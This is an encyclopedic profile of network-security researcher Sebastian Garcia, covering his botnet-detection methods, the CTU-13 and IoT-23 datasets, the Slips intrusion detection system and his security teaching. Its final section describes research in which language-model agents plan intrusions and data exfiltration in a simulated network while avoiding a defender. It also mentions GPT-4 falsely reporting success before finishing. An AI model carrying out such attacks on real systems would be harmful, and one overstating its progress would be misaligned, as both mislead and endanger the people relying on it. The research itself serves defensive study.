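# Sebastian Garcia: from botnet research in Argentina to the Stratosphere Laboratory in Prague

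## Doctoral research on botnets in Argentina and Prague, to 2014

Sebastian Garcia is a network-security researcher and assistant professor at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where he heads the Stratosphere Laboratory. He works mainly on machine learning that models how malware behaves on a network, according to his profile, *Sebastián García*, at the university's Artificial Intelligence Center.

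Garcia's research began with botnets. A botnet is a group of infected computers, or bots, that one operator controls remotely. The bots receive orders and report back over a network connection called the command-and-control channel. The operator can order them to send spam, click on advertisements for money, scan for new victims or flood a target with traffic.

An intrusion detection system is software that watches computers or network traffic for signs of attack. In *Botnets Behavioral Patterns in the Network*, a talk at the Hack.lu security conference, Garcia (2014) reviewed the detection methods of 39 commercial products and companies. He found that 47% used fingerprints or hand-written rules, 34% used reputation lists, and half used anomaly detection, which models what is normal on a network and flags departures from it. Garcia objected that fingerprints can take days to write and miss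 most attacks, that entries on reputation lists may become outdated quickly, and that anomalies are often harmless.

Botnet operators made detection harder by repeatedly changing protocols. A rule written for bots that take orders in IRC chat channels stops working once the operator switches to ordinary web requests. But after the switch, a bot still has to contact its server, usually at intervals, and bots under the same orders still tend to act at the same time. This behavior is visible in network flows, which are summary records of single connections (addresses, ports, duration, packets, bytes) without their content. A detector that uses only flows doesn't need to read the messages between the bots and the server, and it protects the privacy of other users on the network.

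### Synchronism, a survey and two universities

Garcia did his doctorate at the ISISTAN research institute of UNICEN, the National University of the Center of Buenos Aires, with a fellowship from CONICET, Argentina's national research council. He also co-founded MatesLab, a hackerspace (a shared workshop for people who like taking technology apart). It opened in Mar del Plata in 2009, according to *About me* by Veronica Valeros, another co-founder. Valeros and Garcia wrote two conference papers in 2010 about learning at the university and in the hackerspace.

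In the same year, García, Zunino and Campo (2010) presented a first detection method in *Botnet Behavior Detection using Network Synchronism*. It split traffic into time slices, measured how synchronised and how heavy the traffic was, and grouped the results with a clustering algorithm. It did not rely on any particular protocol. In a book chapter of the same title, García, Zunino and Campo (2011) reported that the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless items. In *Detecting botnet traffic from a single host*, García, Zunino and Campo (2015) applied the same clustering algorithm to the traffic of a single infected machine, where there is no second bot to synchronise with. They detected 99.08% of the bot traffic, again with 0.7% false positives, on six captures from their own test-beds.

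Numbers like these were common in the field and hard to check. In *Survey on network-based botnet detection methods*, García, Zunino and Campo (2013) listed 20 properties that every botnet detection paper should have and examined 14 methods closely. García, Grill and colleagues (2014) later noted in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods* that only one of those 14 papers had compared its method with another group's. Most groups kept their data private and described their algorithms incompletely, so nobody could say whether a new method improved on an old one.

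Garcia developed his answer to that problem in Prague while he was still a doctoral student in Argentina. The 2014 comparison uses recordings made on the CTU network in August 2011. *CTU-Capture-Malicious-Malware-GPC-1-1* (Garcia and Uhlíř, 2013) contains long-lived botnet traffic collected at CTU two years later. When the journal received the comparison in October 2013, he was teaching at Argentina's FASTA University and belonged to both ISISTAN and CTU's Agents Technology Group. InfoconDB's *Garcia Sebastian*, a speaker's biography from those years, lists him as a doctoral student at both universities, and the title slide of the October 2014 Hack.lu talk still names both.

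UNICEN awarded Garcia his doctorate for *Identifying, Modeling and Detecting Botnet Behaviors in the Network* (2014), a thesis that presents three detection methods. He released the methods as free software, along with the data. SimDetect looks for structural similarities in clustered botnet traffic. BClus clusters traffic by its connection patterns and applies decision rules to the clusters. CCDetector models the command-and-control channel as a sequence of states. Garcia compared BClus and CCDetector with methods from outside the thesis.

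### How BClus works

BClus takes a file of flows and adds a predicted label to each one. It first splits the file into two-minute windows. Some of the recordings reached 395,000 packets a minute, so short windows keep the computation manageable, and they give an administrator prompt results. They also suit the bots' behavior in these recordings, where a single activity lasted from one to thirty minutes.

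Within each window, BClus groups the flows by source address and minute. For each group, it counts the different source ports used, the different addresses and ports contacted, and the flows, bytes and packets transferred. García and colleagues call each set of counts an instance. A computer fetching a few web pages and a bot sending spam to hundreds of mail servers produce very different instances, regardless of what the packets contain.

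BClus then clusters the instances by expectation-maximization, which treats the data as a mixture of several probability distributions. Starting from a guess, the algorithm calculates how likely each instance is under each distribution, uses those likelihoods to refit the distributions, and repeats until the fit stops improving. BClus assigns each instance to the distribution it most likely came from, then describes each cluster by fifteen numbers, mostly the averages and standard deviations of the instance features.

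BClus learns from labelled examples which clusters belong to botnets. A cluster can contain many machines, and in most of the real botnet clusters, botnet flows made up less than 1% of the total. García and colleagues therefore had to choose the minimum share of botnet flows for labelling a cluster as botnet. They tried ten thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, training on some captures and checking on others, and 0.4% worked best. A rule learner called JRIP then used the labelled clusters to derive if-then rules based on the fifteen numbers. On new traffic, BClus builds new clusters, applies the rules, and labels every flow in a matching cluster as botnet.

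That last step probably caused a good part of the false alarms that followed. A cluster needs only 0.4% botnet flows to count as a botnet cluster in training, so a large majority of the flows in a correctly matched cluster can be unrelated to the botnet.

### The 2014 comparison

The comparison needed a dataset that anyone could download, containing real attacks and real background traffic. None existed, so the group made one, which became known as CTU-13 after its thirteen captures, or scenarios. In each scenario, the researchers infected between one and ten virtual Windows XP machines with one piece of malware and connected them to the university network. They limited the bandwidth but did not filter what the bots sent to the internet. They conceded that this might seem controversial, but they wanted to capture real attacks because they considered this the best way to study and model them.

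Every flow carries one of three labels. Traffic to or from an infected machine is "botnet". Traffic from computers that the researchers knew and controlled, such as routers, proxies and the machines in their laboratory, is "normal". Everything else is "background", meaning that its nature is unknown. In scenario 1, background made up 95.40% of the flows, normal traffic 3.69% and botnet traffic 0.89%.

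BClus was trained on eight scenarios, which contained Rbot, Virut, Sogou and NSIS.ay, and tested on five scenarios with different malware families: Neris, Menti and Murlo. This is much harder than the usual test, which uses new traffic from bots the detector was trained on.

BClus had two competitors, CAMNEP and BotHunter. CAMNEP, another system from the Prague group, combines eight anomaly detectors and needs about 25 minutes of traffic to adapt to a network. BotHunter, which Gu and colleagues published in 2007, looks for the stages of an infection (an inbound scan, an exploit, a download, contact with a controller) and raises an alarm when enough of them appear on one machine.

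The researchers scored all three by machine, on the grounds that an administrator wants to find infected computers and has little use for hundreds of flagged flows. In each five-minute frame, one alarm on an infected machine counted as a detection and one alarm on a normal machine as a false positive. Early detections and early misses weighed more: the weight in frame number N was e^(−0.01N) + 1, which starts near 2 and sinks towards 1. The main summary figure was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

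F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test scenario | BClus, F-measure | BClus, false positive rate | CAMNEP, F-measure | BotHunter, F-measure | "All positive" baseline, F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Neris, spam) | 0.48 | 40% | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 (Neris, spam) | 0.41 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 6 (Menti, scanning) | 0.04 | about 3% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
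| 8 (Murlo, password cracking) | 0.14 | 30% | 0.08 | no detections | 0.67 |
| 9 (Neris, ten bots, spam) | 0.25 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

BClus outscored the other two in four of the five scenarios, but its results were still poor. The last column shows the score of a program that labels everything a botnet. It misses nothing, so its recall is 1, and its precision in these tests was about 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or roughly 0.67. That is higher than the scores of BClus, CAMNEP and BotHunter in every scenario, even though the program is useless because it raises an alarm on every machine.

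García and colleagues attributed the baseline's high score to the labels. The calculation excluded background flows, so the baseline could only be wrong about the small amount of normal traffic. Their metric also contributed, because it divides the false positives in each frame by the number of normal machines present, and the detections by the number of infected ones. A program that flags everything therefore has about the same rate of true and false positives, and adding normal machines would hardly have lowered its score. The F-measure also does not directly count the machines that a detector correctly leaves alone, which matter a great deal to the person who has to answer the alarms.

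Scenarios 1 and 2 used the same bot doing almost the same thing, yet BClus's false positive rate was 40% in one and 20% in the other, a difference the researchers attributed to the background traffic. In scenario 6, one CAMNEP detector, which looks for odd combinations of control bits in packet headers, reached an F-measure of 0.86 by itself. CAMNEP as a whole scored 0.04, so combining the detectors lost nearly all of that signal. BotHunter did best of the three in the same scenario because some of the addresses were on its blacklist. But the blacklist dated from January 2013 and the traffic from August 2011, so they may have been added after the attack.

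The researchers concluded that BClus caught more bots but raised too many false alarms, while CAMNEP raised few but missed most of the bots. They found that each method seemed to suit different botnet behaviour and that blacklists could still be useful. They valued the comparison mainly because it showed what their methods failed to detect, and they called for a shared platform where others could add results. The results are far from the 0.7% in the earlier chapters, although the figures come from different methods and different ways of counting errors. Detection is much harder on a real university network with unfamiliar malware than on a test-bed.

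### The limits of CTU-13

The dataset has remained in use longer than the methods it was built to test. Stratosphere Laboratory's *Real attack traffic. Labelled. And free* puts the number of studies citing it in the thousands, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of such datasets, still lists it. Its weaknesses have therefore carried over into many later studies.

Several of the dataset's limitations were clear from the start. All the infected machines ran Windows XP, the system malware used most when the group designed the experiment. The dataset covers seven malware families, and nine of its thirteen scenarios have a single infected machine, which limits its use for studying bots that act together. Normal labels are few and come from equipment the researchers controlled, so they represent ordinary users poorly. The scoring ignores background traffic, which makes up about 95%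 of the flows in scenario 1, so false alarms on those flows did not count against any detection method. García and colleagues acknowledged the shortage of normal labels and of different botnets, and were already recording a larger dataset.

The 2014 comparison used unidirectional flows, which record each direction of a conversation separately. Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset* now advises against using them, because bidirectional flows gave better results, distinguish client from server and carry more detailed labels. The first release of the dataset withheld the complete packet recordings for privacy. Garcia (2015), in *New dataset CTU-13 extended now includes pcap files of normal traffic*, added truncated versions that keep the packet headers readable but leave out the users' data.

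*Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method* (2019), a paper by researchers elsewhere, objects that the captures are too short for models of traffic that rises and falls in regular cycles. The objection is fair, because twelve of the thirteen last less than a day and the longest lasts about 67 hours, so no detector can learn from them what a normal week looks like. *Cyber Attack Detection thanks to Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), which uses CTU-13, warns that the structure of a network shapes what a model learns and makes overfitting likely. Since all thirteen captures come from one university, a model trained on them may learn that university's network instead of the botnet.

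*SoK* (2022), a review of labelled and unlabelled data in threat detection, criticises datasets that researchers produce by infecting machines in a controlled, simulated network. It does not single out CTU-13, and the criticism applies only in part to that dataset, because its background traffic is real and its bots could reach the internet. The review also observes that behaviour which is anomalous in one network may be normal in another, so a high score on CTU-13 is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on any other network.

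### CCDetector and the command-and-control channel

CCDetector, the third method of the thesis, follows one connection over a long time, whereas BClus examines everything an address does in a minute. The idea came from watching bots for weeks. In *Identifying and modeling botnet C&C behaviors*, García, Uhlíř and Rehak (2014) analysed a long capture of a botnet whose channels ran over UDP, TCP and HTTP, and found timing regularities that let them describe all three in one model. In the Hack.lu talk, Garcia showed one bot that had used the same three protocols simultaneously over 57 days.

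CCDetector first groups all flows that share a source address, destination address, destination port and protocol. If a bot contacts its server once a day, each flow looks normal on its own, and only the series reveals the bot. The program then assigns each flow a letter based on its size, duration and periodicity. It measures periodicity by how much each wait between flows differs from the previous wait. For flows at minutes 0, 10 and 20, both waits are 10 minutes, so the difference is zero and the series is perfectly regular. Size and duration each have three levels and periodicity has four (strong, weak, none, or too little data to tell), which makes 36 possible states. The letter "a", for instance, is a small, short flow in a strongly periodic series. The grouped flows become a string of letters, with a zero wherever there was a timeout.

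Garcia considered the transitions between letters more important than the letters themselves, and a Markov chain is a natural way to store them. It is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state from each current state. In a toy table from the talk, "a" leads to "b" with probability 0.6, "b" to "c" with 0.7, and "c" back to "a" with 0.7. Starting from "a", the string "abca" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 0.29. The string "aacc" has probability zero because "c" never follows "c".

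In training, CCDetector builds one such table for each labelled connection and stores it with the probability that the table assigns to the string it was built from. To classify an unknown connection, it computes the probability of the new string under every stored table. It discards the tables where this probability is too far from the stored one, then uses the label of the closest remaining table.

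CCDetector performed far better than BClus. Garcia reported an average F-measure of 78%, with a best of 93%, and an average false positive rate of 10%. In scenario 1, CCDetector caught every infected machine and reached an F-measure of 0.92 with 5% false positives, compared with 0.48 and 40% for BClus. It also clearly beat the "all positive" baseline. The comparison calls for some caution, because the counts for normal machines in scenario 1 add up to 268 for CCDetector but to between 69 and 74 for the other methods, so the scores do not seem to be based on quite the same data.

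Garcia traced the remaining errors to experiments in which no trained model resembled the botnet under test. Because CCDetector models known behaviour, it can recognise a new channel that behaves like an old one, even at a new address and on a new port, but it cannot recognise a channel that behaves unlike any it was trained on. More recordings would help, and so would running the models on live traffic, which he proposed at the end of the talk as a way to block connections by their behaviour, regardless of address, port or content. Garcia (2015), in *Modelling the network behaviour of malware to block malicious patterns*, brought the Markov chains into the Stratosphere project.

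## Building the Stratosphere Laboratory and teaching at CTU, from 2013

Garcia brought the Markov chains into Stratosphere when the laboratory was about two years old. On GitHub, the laboratory gives 2013 as its founding year, and its website's team page presents it as a continuation of his doctoral work. His thesis dates from 2014, so he must have started the laboratory before he finished the doctorate.

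In its early years Stratosphere was mainly a software project. *An Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks for Botnet Detection Behavior* (2016), by Torres, Catania and colleagues, describes it as an effort to give non-governmental organisations (NGOs) an intrusion prevention system, which detects intrusions and can also block them. CTU and Argentina's Universidad Nacional de Cuyo worked on it together. Stratosphere has since become the cybersecurity group of CTU's Artificial Intelligence Center, which is part of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. According to the AI Center's *Cybersecurity* page, the group has more than a dozen projects on network security, the privacy and security of machine learning, and malware in household devices.

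In *Shoutout To NLnet Foundation, Our Continuous Supporter!* (2024), the Stratosphere Laboratory writes that it always struggled to fund free software for journalists, activists and human rights defenders, because an applied research laboratory finds it hard to do anything that doesn't end in a paper. NLnet, a foundation that has supported open-internet projects since 1997, including Tor and WireGuard, funded the group at the start. The group writes that it exists "in a sense" because of that first grant. Avast, the Prague antivirus company, later paid for research on household devices, and the Avast Foundation paid for work with NGOs.

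### Two papers with Catania, 2016

Carlos Catania, a researcher at Universidad Nacional de Cuyo, worked with Garcia on two attempts to take the thesis's behavioural models further. *Detecting DGA malware traffic through behavioral models* (Erquiaga, Catania and García, 2016) applied Markov models to malware that invents its own domain names. Such malware uses an algorithm to generate random-looking names and looks them up one after another until one leads to its operator's server. Blacklists are of little use because nobody can predict the names, but the long run of lookups has a recognisable pattern. The researchers tested the models in time windows, as a detector on a live network would have to operate. They reported that every model clearly separated malicious lookups from normal ones and that most had a good detection rate.

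The Markov chain ignores everything before the current letter. To address this weakness, Torres and colleagues replaced it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items.

Torres and colleagues used the same kind of symbol string as CCDetector, but with a larger alphabet of 50 symbols, five of which record the time between flows. They turned each symbol into a row of 50 numbers, with a 1 in the symbol's position and 0 everywhere else, and fed the rows to a network with 128 hidden units.

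They trained it on one CTU-13 capture, with 2,101 connections from the Neris botnet and 713 normal ones. A network trained on such unbalanced data tends to classify everything as botnet traffic, so they also tried balancing the classes by discarding botnet connections at random (undersampling) or duplicating normal ones (oversampling). For the final test they used a capture of a different botnet, DonBot, with 188 botnet and 300 normal connections.

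| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neris, classes left uneven | 0.980 | 0.037 |
| Neris, undersampling | 0.968 | 0.020 |
| Neris, oversampling | 0.960 | 0.011 |
| DonBot, after training on Neris | 0.809 | 0.030 |

The DonBot figures mean that the network caught about 152 of the 188 botnet connections and raised nine false alarms. Almost all the connections it caught were easy cases, so the result is less impressive than it looks for a botnet the network had never seen. It recognised 99.9% of the connection attempts, in which a bot tries to open a connection and gets no further, but missed most of the HTTP and HTTPS traffic, which included several of DonBot's command-and-control channels. Torres and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which most of the Neris connections were failed attempts and none of the normal connections were. The network could therefore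 score well by learning to spot attempts, which the researchers concede any system administrator can do.

Their experiment with sequence length supports the same conclusion. They had chosen an LSTM because it can retain information over long sequences, but it detected 95.3% of the Neris traffic from only the first four symbols of each connection, and 97.0% from 25. They settled on ten to save computation. The paper therefore hardly tests whether a longer memory helps, because the data rarely required one.

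### How Slips decides

The laboratory's main software is Slips, short for Stratosphere Linux IPS. The group introduced it in 2016 and substantially rewrote it in 2019, according to the AI Center's *Stratosphere Linux IPS*.

Slips can read live or recorded traffic. It passes packets to Zeek, an open-source network monitor, which turns them into flows and into logs for protocols such as DNS and HTTP. According to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Architecture*, Slips then builds a profile for every IP address that appears and divides each profile into time windows, one hour long by default. It adds what it can find out about the address, such as the device's manufacturer, the domain names that have pointed to it, and any blacklist entry. Detection modules analyze this shared data in parallel, each checking for a different kind of threat.

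When a module finds something, it records a piece of evidence against the address, with one of five threat levels. If a laptop looks up a domain name but never connects to it, for example, Slips rates that as low. Pinging one address after another to see which machines answer is medium, and guessing passwords is high. Slips adds up the evidence within the hour, and only when the total crosses a threshold does it issue an alert, mark the hour as malicious and, if the user has switched blocking on, block the laptop. The alert includes a confidence value between 0 and 1, which rises with the accumulated evidence. Critical findings, such as the download of a malicious file, lead directly to a block. The total resets each hour, so a machine that someone has cleaned doesn't stay marked as infected.

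The individual rules can be simple. The password-guessing module reports an address after nine SSH login attempts by default, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Detection modules*. Another rule measures the randomness of text in certain DNS answers, because the laboratory treats highly random text there as a sign of encoded or encrypted data.

Much of this continues the doctoral work. Slips works on flows and evaluates a machine over a period, much as the 2014 comparison scored detectors by machine and time frame. Accumulating evidence is also a sensible response to the false alarms that made BClus impractical. Slips still uses recurrent networks, and in July 2024 the group repaired that module and added a new model, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *New Slips version v1.1 is here!*. CCDetector followed a connection for as long as it lasted, but Slips divides traffic into one-hour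 windows unless the user widens them, so a bot that contacts its server once a day leaves each contact in a different window.

Slips also relies on methods that Garcia had criticised in 2014. According to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Slips* home page, it uses more than 40 feeds of known malicious addresses, and hand-written expert rules where the models fall short. This is reasonable, since the 2014 comparison found that blacklists could still be useful. The group's claim that the models catch command-and-control channels "that match nothing known" is harder to accept as it stands, because CCDetector failed on channels unlike those in its training data, the LSTM missed most of DonBot's web traffic, and the group publishes no detection rates with the claim.

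Slips's main authors are Garcia and Alya Gomaa, and more than a dozen other people have contributed. Version 1.1.21, released on 1 June according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *New Slips version v1.1.21 is here* (2026), can also detect exit nodes of the Tor anonymity network and logins over telnet, rlogin and rsh, three old unencrypted protocols. Most of the other changes protect Slips itself. It now cleans its inputs, accepts connections to its web interface only from the machine it runs on, and stops if a core module fails. The April release, described in Stratosphere Laboratory's *New Slips version v1.1.20 is here* (2026), had already made it skip part of the traffic during a flood. These precautions matter more than in most programs because an intrusion detection system has to read whatever attackers send.

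### Household devices, phones and CivilSphere

After CTU-13, the laboratory went on to record malware on other kinds of machines. Its IoT-23 dataset covers the "internet of things", or connected household and industrial devices, and was first published in January 2020, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Aposemat IoT-23* (2020). It has 20 captures of malware running on such devices and three of uninfected devices, recorded in 2018 and 2019. The laboratory reports a total of more than 760 million packets and 325 million labelled flows over some 500 hours. That is roughly 650,000 flows an hour, far more than a household device normally produces, so scanning or flooding by the malware probably accounts for most of them.

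IoT-23 has the same shortage of normal traffic that limited CTU-13, since its three benign captures can't represent the variety of devices in people's homes. Stratosphere Laboratory has prepared a second version with eight benign captures, which it still marks as unfinished. A later dataset, CTU-SME-11, does more to address the shortage. Štěpán Bendl made it for a master's thesis at CTU in 2023, under Garcia and Valeros. According to Stratosphere Laboratory, it covers 11 devices in a small-company setting over seven days and contains 99 million flows labelled by experts. Its week of traffic also partly makes up for the short captures of CTU-13.

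A remote access trojan is malware that lets someone else control a device, and the Stratosphere Laboratory knew of no good way to detect one from a phone's traffic. Its *Android Mischief Dataset* (2020) therefore offered recordings of seven such trojans on Android phones, and the laboratory has since added an eighth. Kamila Babayeva and Garcia explain in *Analysis of DroidJack v4.4 RAT Network Traffic* that the researchers ran each trojan themselves and tried to use every function it had. The recordings therefore show what each function looks like on the network, but they are less helpful for estimating how often a detector would catch a real spy, who may use one or two functions and otherwise stay inactive. Babayeva later wrote detection methods for the dataset, published as *android_rat_detection_methods*, in connection with a bachelor's thesis at CTU.

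The trojan research belonged to CivilSphere, a project that the laboratory began in 2018 to protect journalists, activists and NGOs from targeted attacks. Such people make attractive targets for powerful opponents and can rarely afford commercial protection. Stratosphere Laboratory's *CivilSphere Project* describes three free services:

- With the Emergency VPN, a person sends all of a phone's traffic through the laboratory for a few days, and the team examines it for signs of infection or attack.
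- Anyone at risk can forward a suspicious email and ask whether it is an attack.
- An NGO can install a small program that sends flows from its network to CTU, where machine-learning models look for infected computers.

The third service shows the practical value of working with flows. An NGO that protects confidential sources could hardly hand over the content of its communications, but it can share summary records under a non-disclosure agreement. *Czech Technical University in Prague's CivilSphere project* lists more than 50 phone assessments, more than 5,000 computers under continuous monitoring, and over ten reports to app developers about insecure technology. These figures measure how much work the team has done but don't include how many attacks it found.

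### Garcia's posts at CTU

Garcia's undated official profile at the AIC lists his assistant professorship, his leadership of Stratosphere and two posts connected with Avast: director of a joint laboratory and holder of the Avast Chair. The 2026 website of his course still lists him as an assistant professor, and Novinky.cz's *V Česku vyvinuli kyberpast na hackery vylepšenou o AI* (2026), a Czech news report from the middle of the year, calls him head of the laboratory.

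He may no longer hold the Avast positions. CTU identified him as head of the joint laboratory in *Aposemat IoT-23*, its announcement of the IoT-23 dataset, but his biography on the 2026 course website mentions neither the laboratory nor the chair. It does say he co-founded the Independent Fund for Women in Tech.

### Introduction to Security

The laboratory has taught the course Introduction to Security at CTU since 2017. The 14-week, six-credit course is part of the Open Informatics master's programme, and its lecturers are Garcia and Tomáš Pevný. Classes alternate between attack and defence. Students scan a network, break into a machine and extend their access, then learn to secure systems and find intruders. CTU's *Subject description* also lists malware analysis, web attacks, mobile security and machine learning on network flows, which is Garcia's own field. The stated aim is to prepare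 students for research or for junior jobs in penetration testing (attacking systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses).

In September 2024 the laboratory made the course free to anyone online. By then more than 400 students had finished it, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Czech Technical University in Prague's "Introduction to Security" Class* (2024). In the first online year 1,503 people from 84 countries registered and 220 earned a certificate, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *The Online Course "Introduction to Security" Attracted 1200 Participants This Year!* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the totals were 2,348 students from 103 countries and 353 certificates, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Registrations are OPEN for the "Introduction to Security" course 2026* (2026). About 15% of those who enrol therefore finish. The university's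 article also states that more than 3,000 students have completed the course since 2017. That figure doesn't fit the laboratory's and probably counts enrolments.

The laboratory built StratoCyberLab, a practice range where students can legally learn to break into computers. It runs entirely on the student's own machine. The team made the first version in four weeks and launched it in May 2024, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Introducing StratoCyberLab*. One command starts a set of containers, which are isolated environments that behave much like separate computers. One container is the student's attacking machine and others are the targets, while a web page tracks the exercises. Students can ask a language model for help, and it also runs locally. Stratosphere Laboratory's *StratoCyberLab* (2024) requires no login and collects no data. Without the model, it needs about 2 GB of spare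 memory, so an ordinary laptop is enough.

Garcia has written that he believes in an education in which students decide what, where and when to learn, and teach themselves, and that teachers differ from students only in knowing better how to learn. The idea recalls the papers on university and hackerspace learning that he wrote with Valeros in 2010. The free version of the course comes fairly close to this ideal, with recordings, a range that students can use at any hour, and no weekly assignments or final exam. CTU students have both, as do those who take the professional version, which includes an official certificate and costs 25,000 Czech crowns, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *FEL_320 Introduction to Computer Security*. All of them follow a syllabus set by the teachers, so they have less choice over what they learn than over where or when. A thesis gives a student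 more choice, and Garcia's topics include artificial intelligence for civil society and NGOs, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *Sebastián García, Ph.D*.

In May 2026 the laboratory announced that Garcia had received the Dean's Award for outstanding teaching in the winter semester of 2025/2026. He shared the lecturer category with the mathematician Kateřina Helisová. The committee gave particular weight to students' written comments and also considered nominations from heads of department, the quality of study materials and academic rigour, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *Dean of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering Recognizes Outstanding Teaching Performance*. 34% of the faculty's students answered the student survey.

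## Language models as network attackers: work with Rigaki, Lukáš and Catania, from 2023

Garcia's detectors try to recognise attackers by their traffic. Since 2023 he has also helped build attackers that use language models to plan intrusions into a simulated network, mostly with Maria Rigaki, Ondřej Lukáš and Carlos Catania. Rigaki's doctoral thesis at Czech Technical University in Prague, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), which Garcia supervised, examines how attackers can disguise malware from antivirus software and how language models can plan attacks. Lukáš, also at the university, helped develop the simulated network and is first author of a 2026 study that uses it. Catania is the Argentine researcher who wrote the two 2016 papers with Garcia. Rigaki and Garcia were studying attack methods well before 2023. *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight* (2018),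 for example, is about adapting malware's communication to avoid detection.

An LLM agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024), a literature review, adds that an agent makes a plan and carries it out with a set of tools. The agents in Garcia's work have only five tools, each a move in a game.

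### NetSecGame

The game, NetSecGame, simulates a company network. Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Out of the Cage*, together with their first agents. The attacker starts in control of one office computer and one server on the internet. To win, it must find a particular piece of data inside the company and move it to the outside server.

After each move, the attacker receives a list of the networks and hosts it knows about, the hosts it controls, and the services and data it has found on them. It can take five actions: scan a network for hosts, look for services on a host, exploit a service to take control of its host, search a controlled host for data, and copy data from one controlled host to another. Each action is a single abstract command with a few parameters. The game doesn't supply a list of permitted moves, so the attacker has to work out which moves are possible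 from what it has found.

The 2023 experiments used two layouts with five servers each. The "small" scenario has one office computer and the "full" scenario has five. The shortest solution takes five steps in either, but Rigaki and colleagues put the number of possible states in the full scenario at about 2 × 10²². The number is so large because each host can be unknown, known or controlled, each network and service can be known or unknown, and each piece of data can end up on any host. The game can also change the addresses, the location of the data and the target in every episode (one complete game), so an agent can't win by memorising a route.

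An optional defender watches every move and counts how often the attacker uses each type of action over the whole episode, in unbroken runs and within a window of recent moves. It does nothing below a set threshold, above which it detects the attacker with some probability. It always detects an attacker that repeats certain actions with identical parameters too many times. Detection ends the game, even if the same move would otherwise have won it.

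This defender's task is easier than that of Slips in that it observes the attacker's actions directly, whereas Slips has to infer them from flows. In 2023 the attacker was also the only party acting on the network, so the defender had no harmless activity to flag by mistake.

### An attacker without training

The usual way to build a player for such a game is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Rigaki and colleagues used Q-learning as their main baseline. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In its standard form, it corrects that value after every move, using the reward r and the best value available in the next state s′:

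Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In Q-learning, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets the weight of future rewards. NetSecGame deducts 1 point for every step and 50 for detection, and gives 100 for reaching the goal. The Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes. Its table identifies states by their concrete addresses, so the researchers had to keep the addresses fixed for this agent while they changed them for the language models.

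The language-model agent follows ReAct, an existing method that alternates reasoning and acting. In the first stage, the program gives the model the rules and the current list of discoveries, and prompts it to list the objects and what could be done with each. In the second, the program gives the model that analysis, an example of each action and a record of recent moves, and prompts it to choose the best next action. The program checks that the action is valid and sends it to the game. It then reads the new state and labels the move helpful if anything changed.

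None of this changes the model. It relies on what it learned about networks and security in its original training, and receives the new addresses as text. As a result, the agent can play on a network it has never seen, but it learns nothing from one episode to the next.

### Results in 2023

Rigaki and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in the small scenario without a defender. With the ReAct design and a limit of 60 steps, GPT-4 won all thirty games and GPT-3.5-turbo a third of them. A simpler agent that used one prompt per move won none with GPT-3.5-turbo, which kept repeating itself. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 with ReAct against the baselines:

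| Agent, 60-step limit for ReAct | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-4 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| Random, never repeating a move | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Random | 13% | 3% | 19% | 2% |

The results without a defender are less striking when compared with the third row, where a program that picked valid moves at random and never repeated one won more than half its games in the small scenario. Avoiding repeats worked so well partly because the researchers had set every valid action to succeed, so there was never a reason to try one again.

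With the defender in the full scenario, Q-learning won 71% of its games and GPT-4 won 50%. GPT-4 played only 30 games, so its true win rate could easily be anywhere between about 33% and 67%, but 71% is outside that range. Q-learning also won more often with the defender than without it. Rigaki and colleagues suggest that detection taught it to avoid repetition, which helps even when there is no defender. GPT-4 had no such training and wasn't told to avoid detection, and it sometimes checked every host in turn, which is the kind of pattern the defender counts. The defender caught it in 43% of the games, and only two of its fifteen losses came from running out of steps. The comparison slightly favours Q-learning, which had fixed addresses and 50,000 practice games.

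The researchers also asked eight people to play the small scenario without a defender, for 22 sessions in all. They took 17.68 moves on average. Their average score of 82.32 is 100 minus that number, which implies that they won every session. GPT-4's average score of 83.10 corresponds to about 17 moves. The 2023 preprint describes the players as having varying degrees of security knowledge, but the peer-reviewed version of *Out of the Cage*, presented at a conference in Rome in February 2024, calls them "human experts". GPT-4's result is much less impressive under the earlier description. Both versions call the test informal.

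Results were similar in a different simulator, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. GPT-4 took over a chain of ten machines in all ten runs, in 31 steps on average, while a trained deep Q-learning agent needed 22.3. In early experiments the language model sometimes reported success with one machine left to take over, so the researchers told it that the network had more than 20 computers.

In *Prompt. Exploit. Repeat*, an extended version of the study, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues (2024) report a success rate of up to 53.3% in the hardest defended scenario, one more win in thirty games than before. They also write that the agents outperform conventional reinforcement learning, and Stratosphere's *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity* repeats the claim. The claim holds for the undefended games but not for the hardest defended scenario, where the group's next paper still lists Q-learning at 71%.

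### Hackphyr, a small local model

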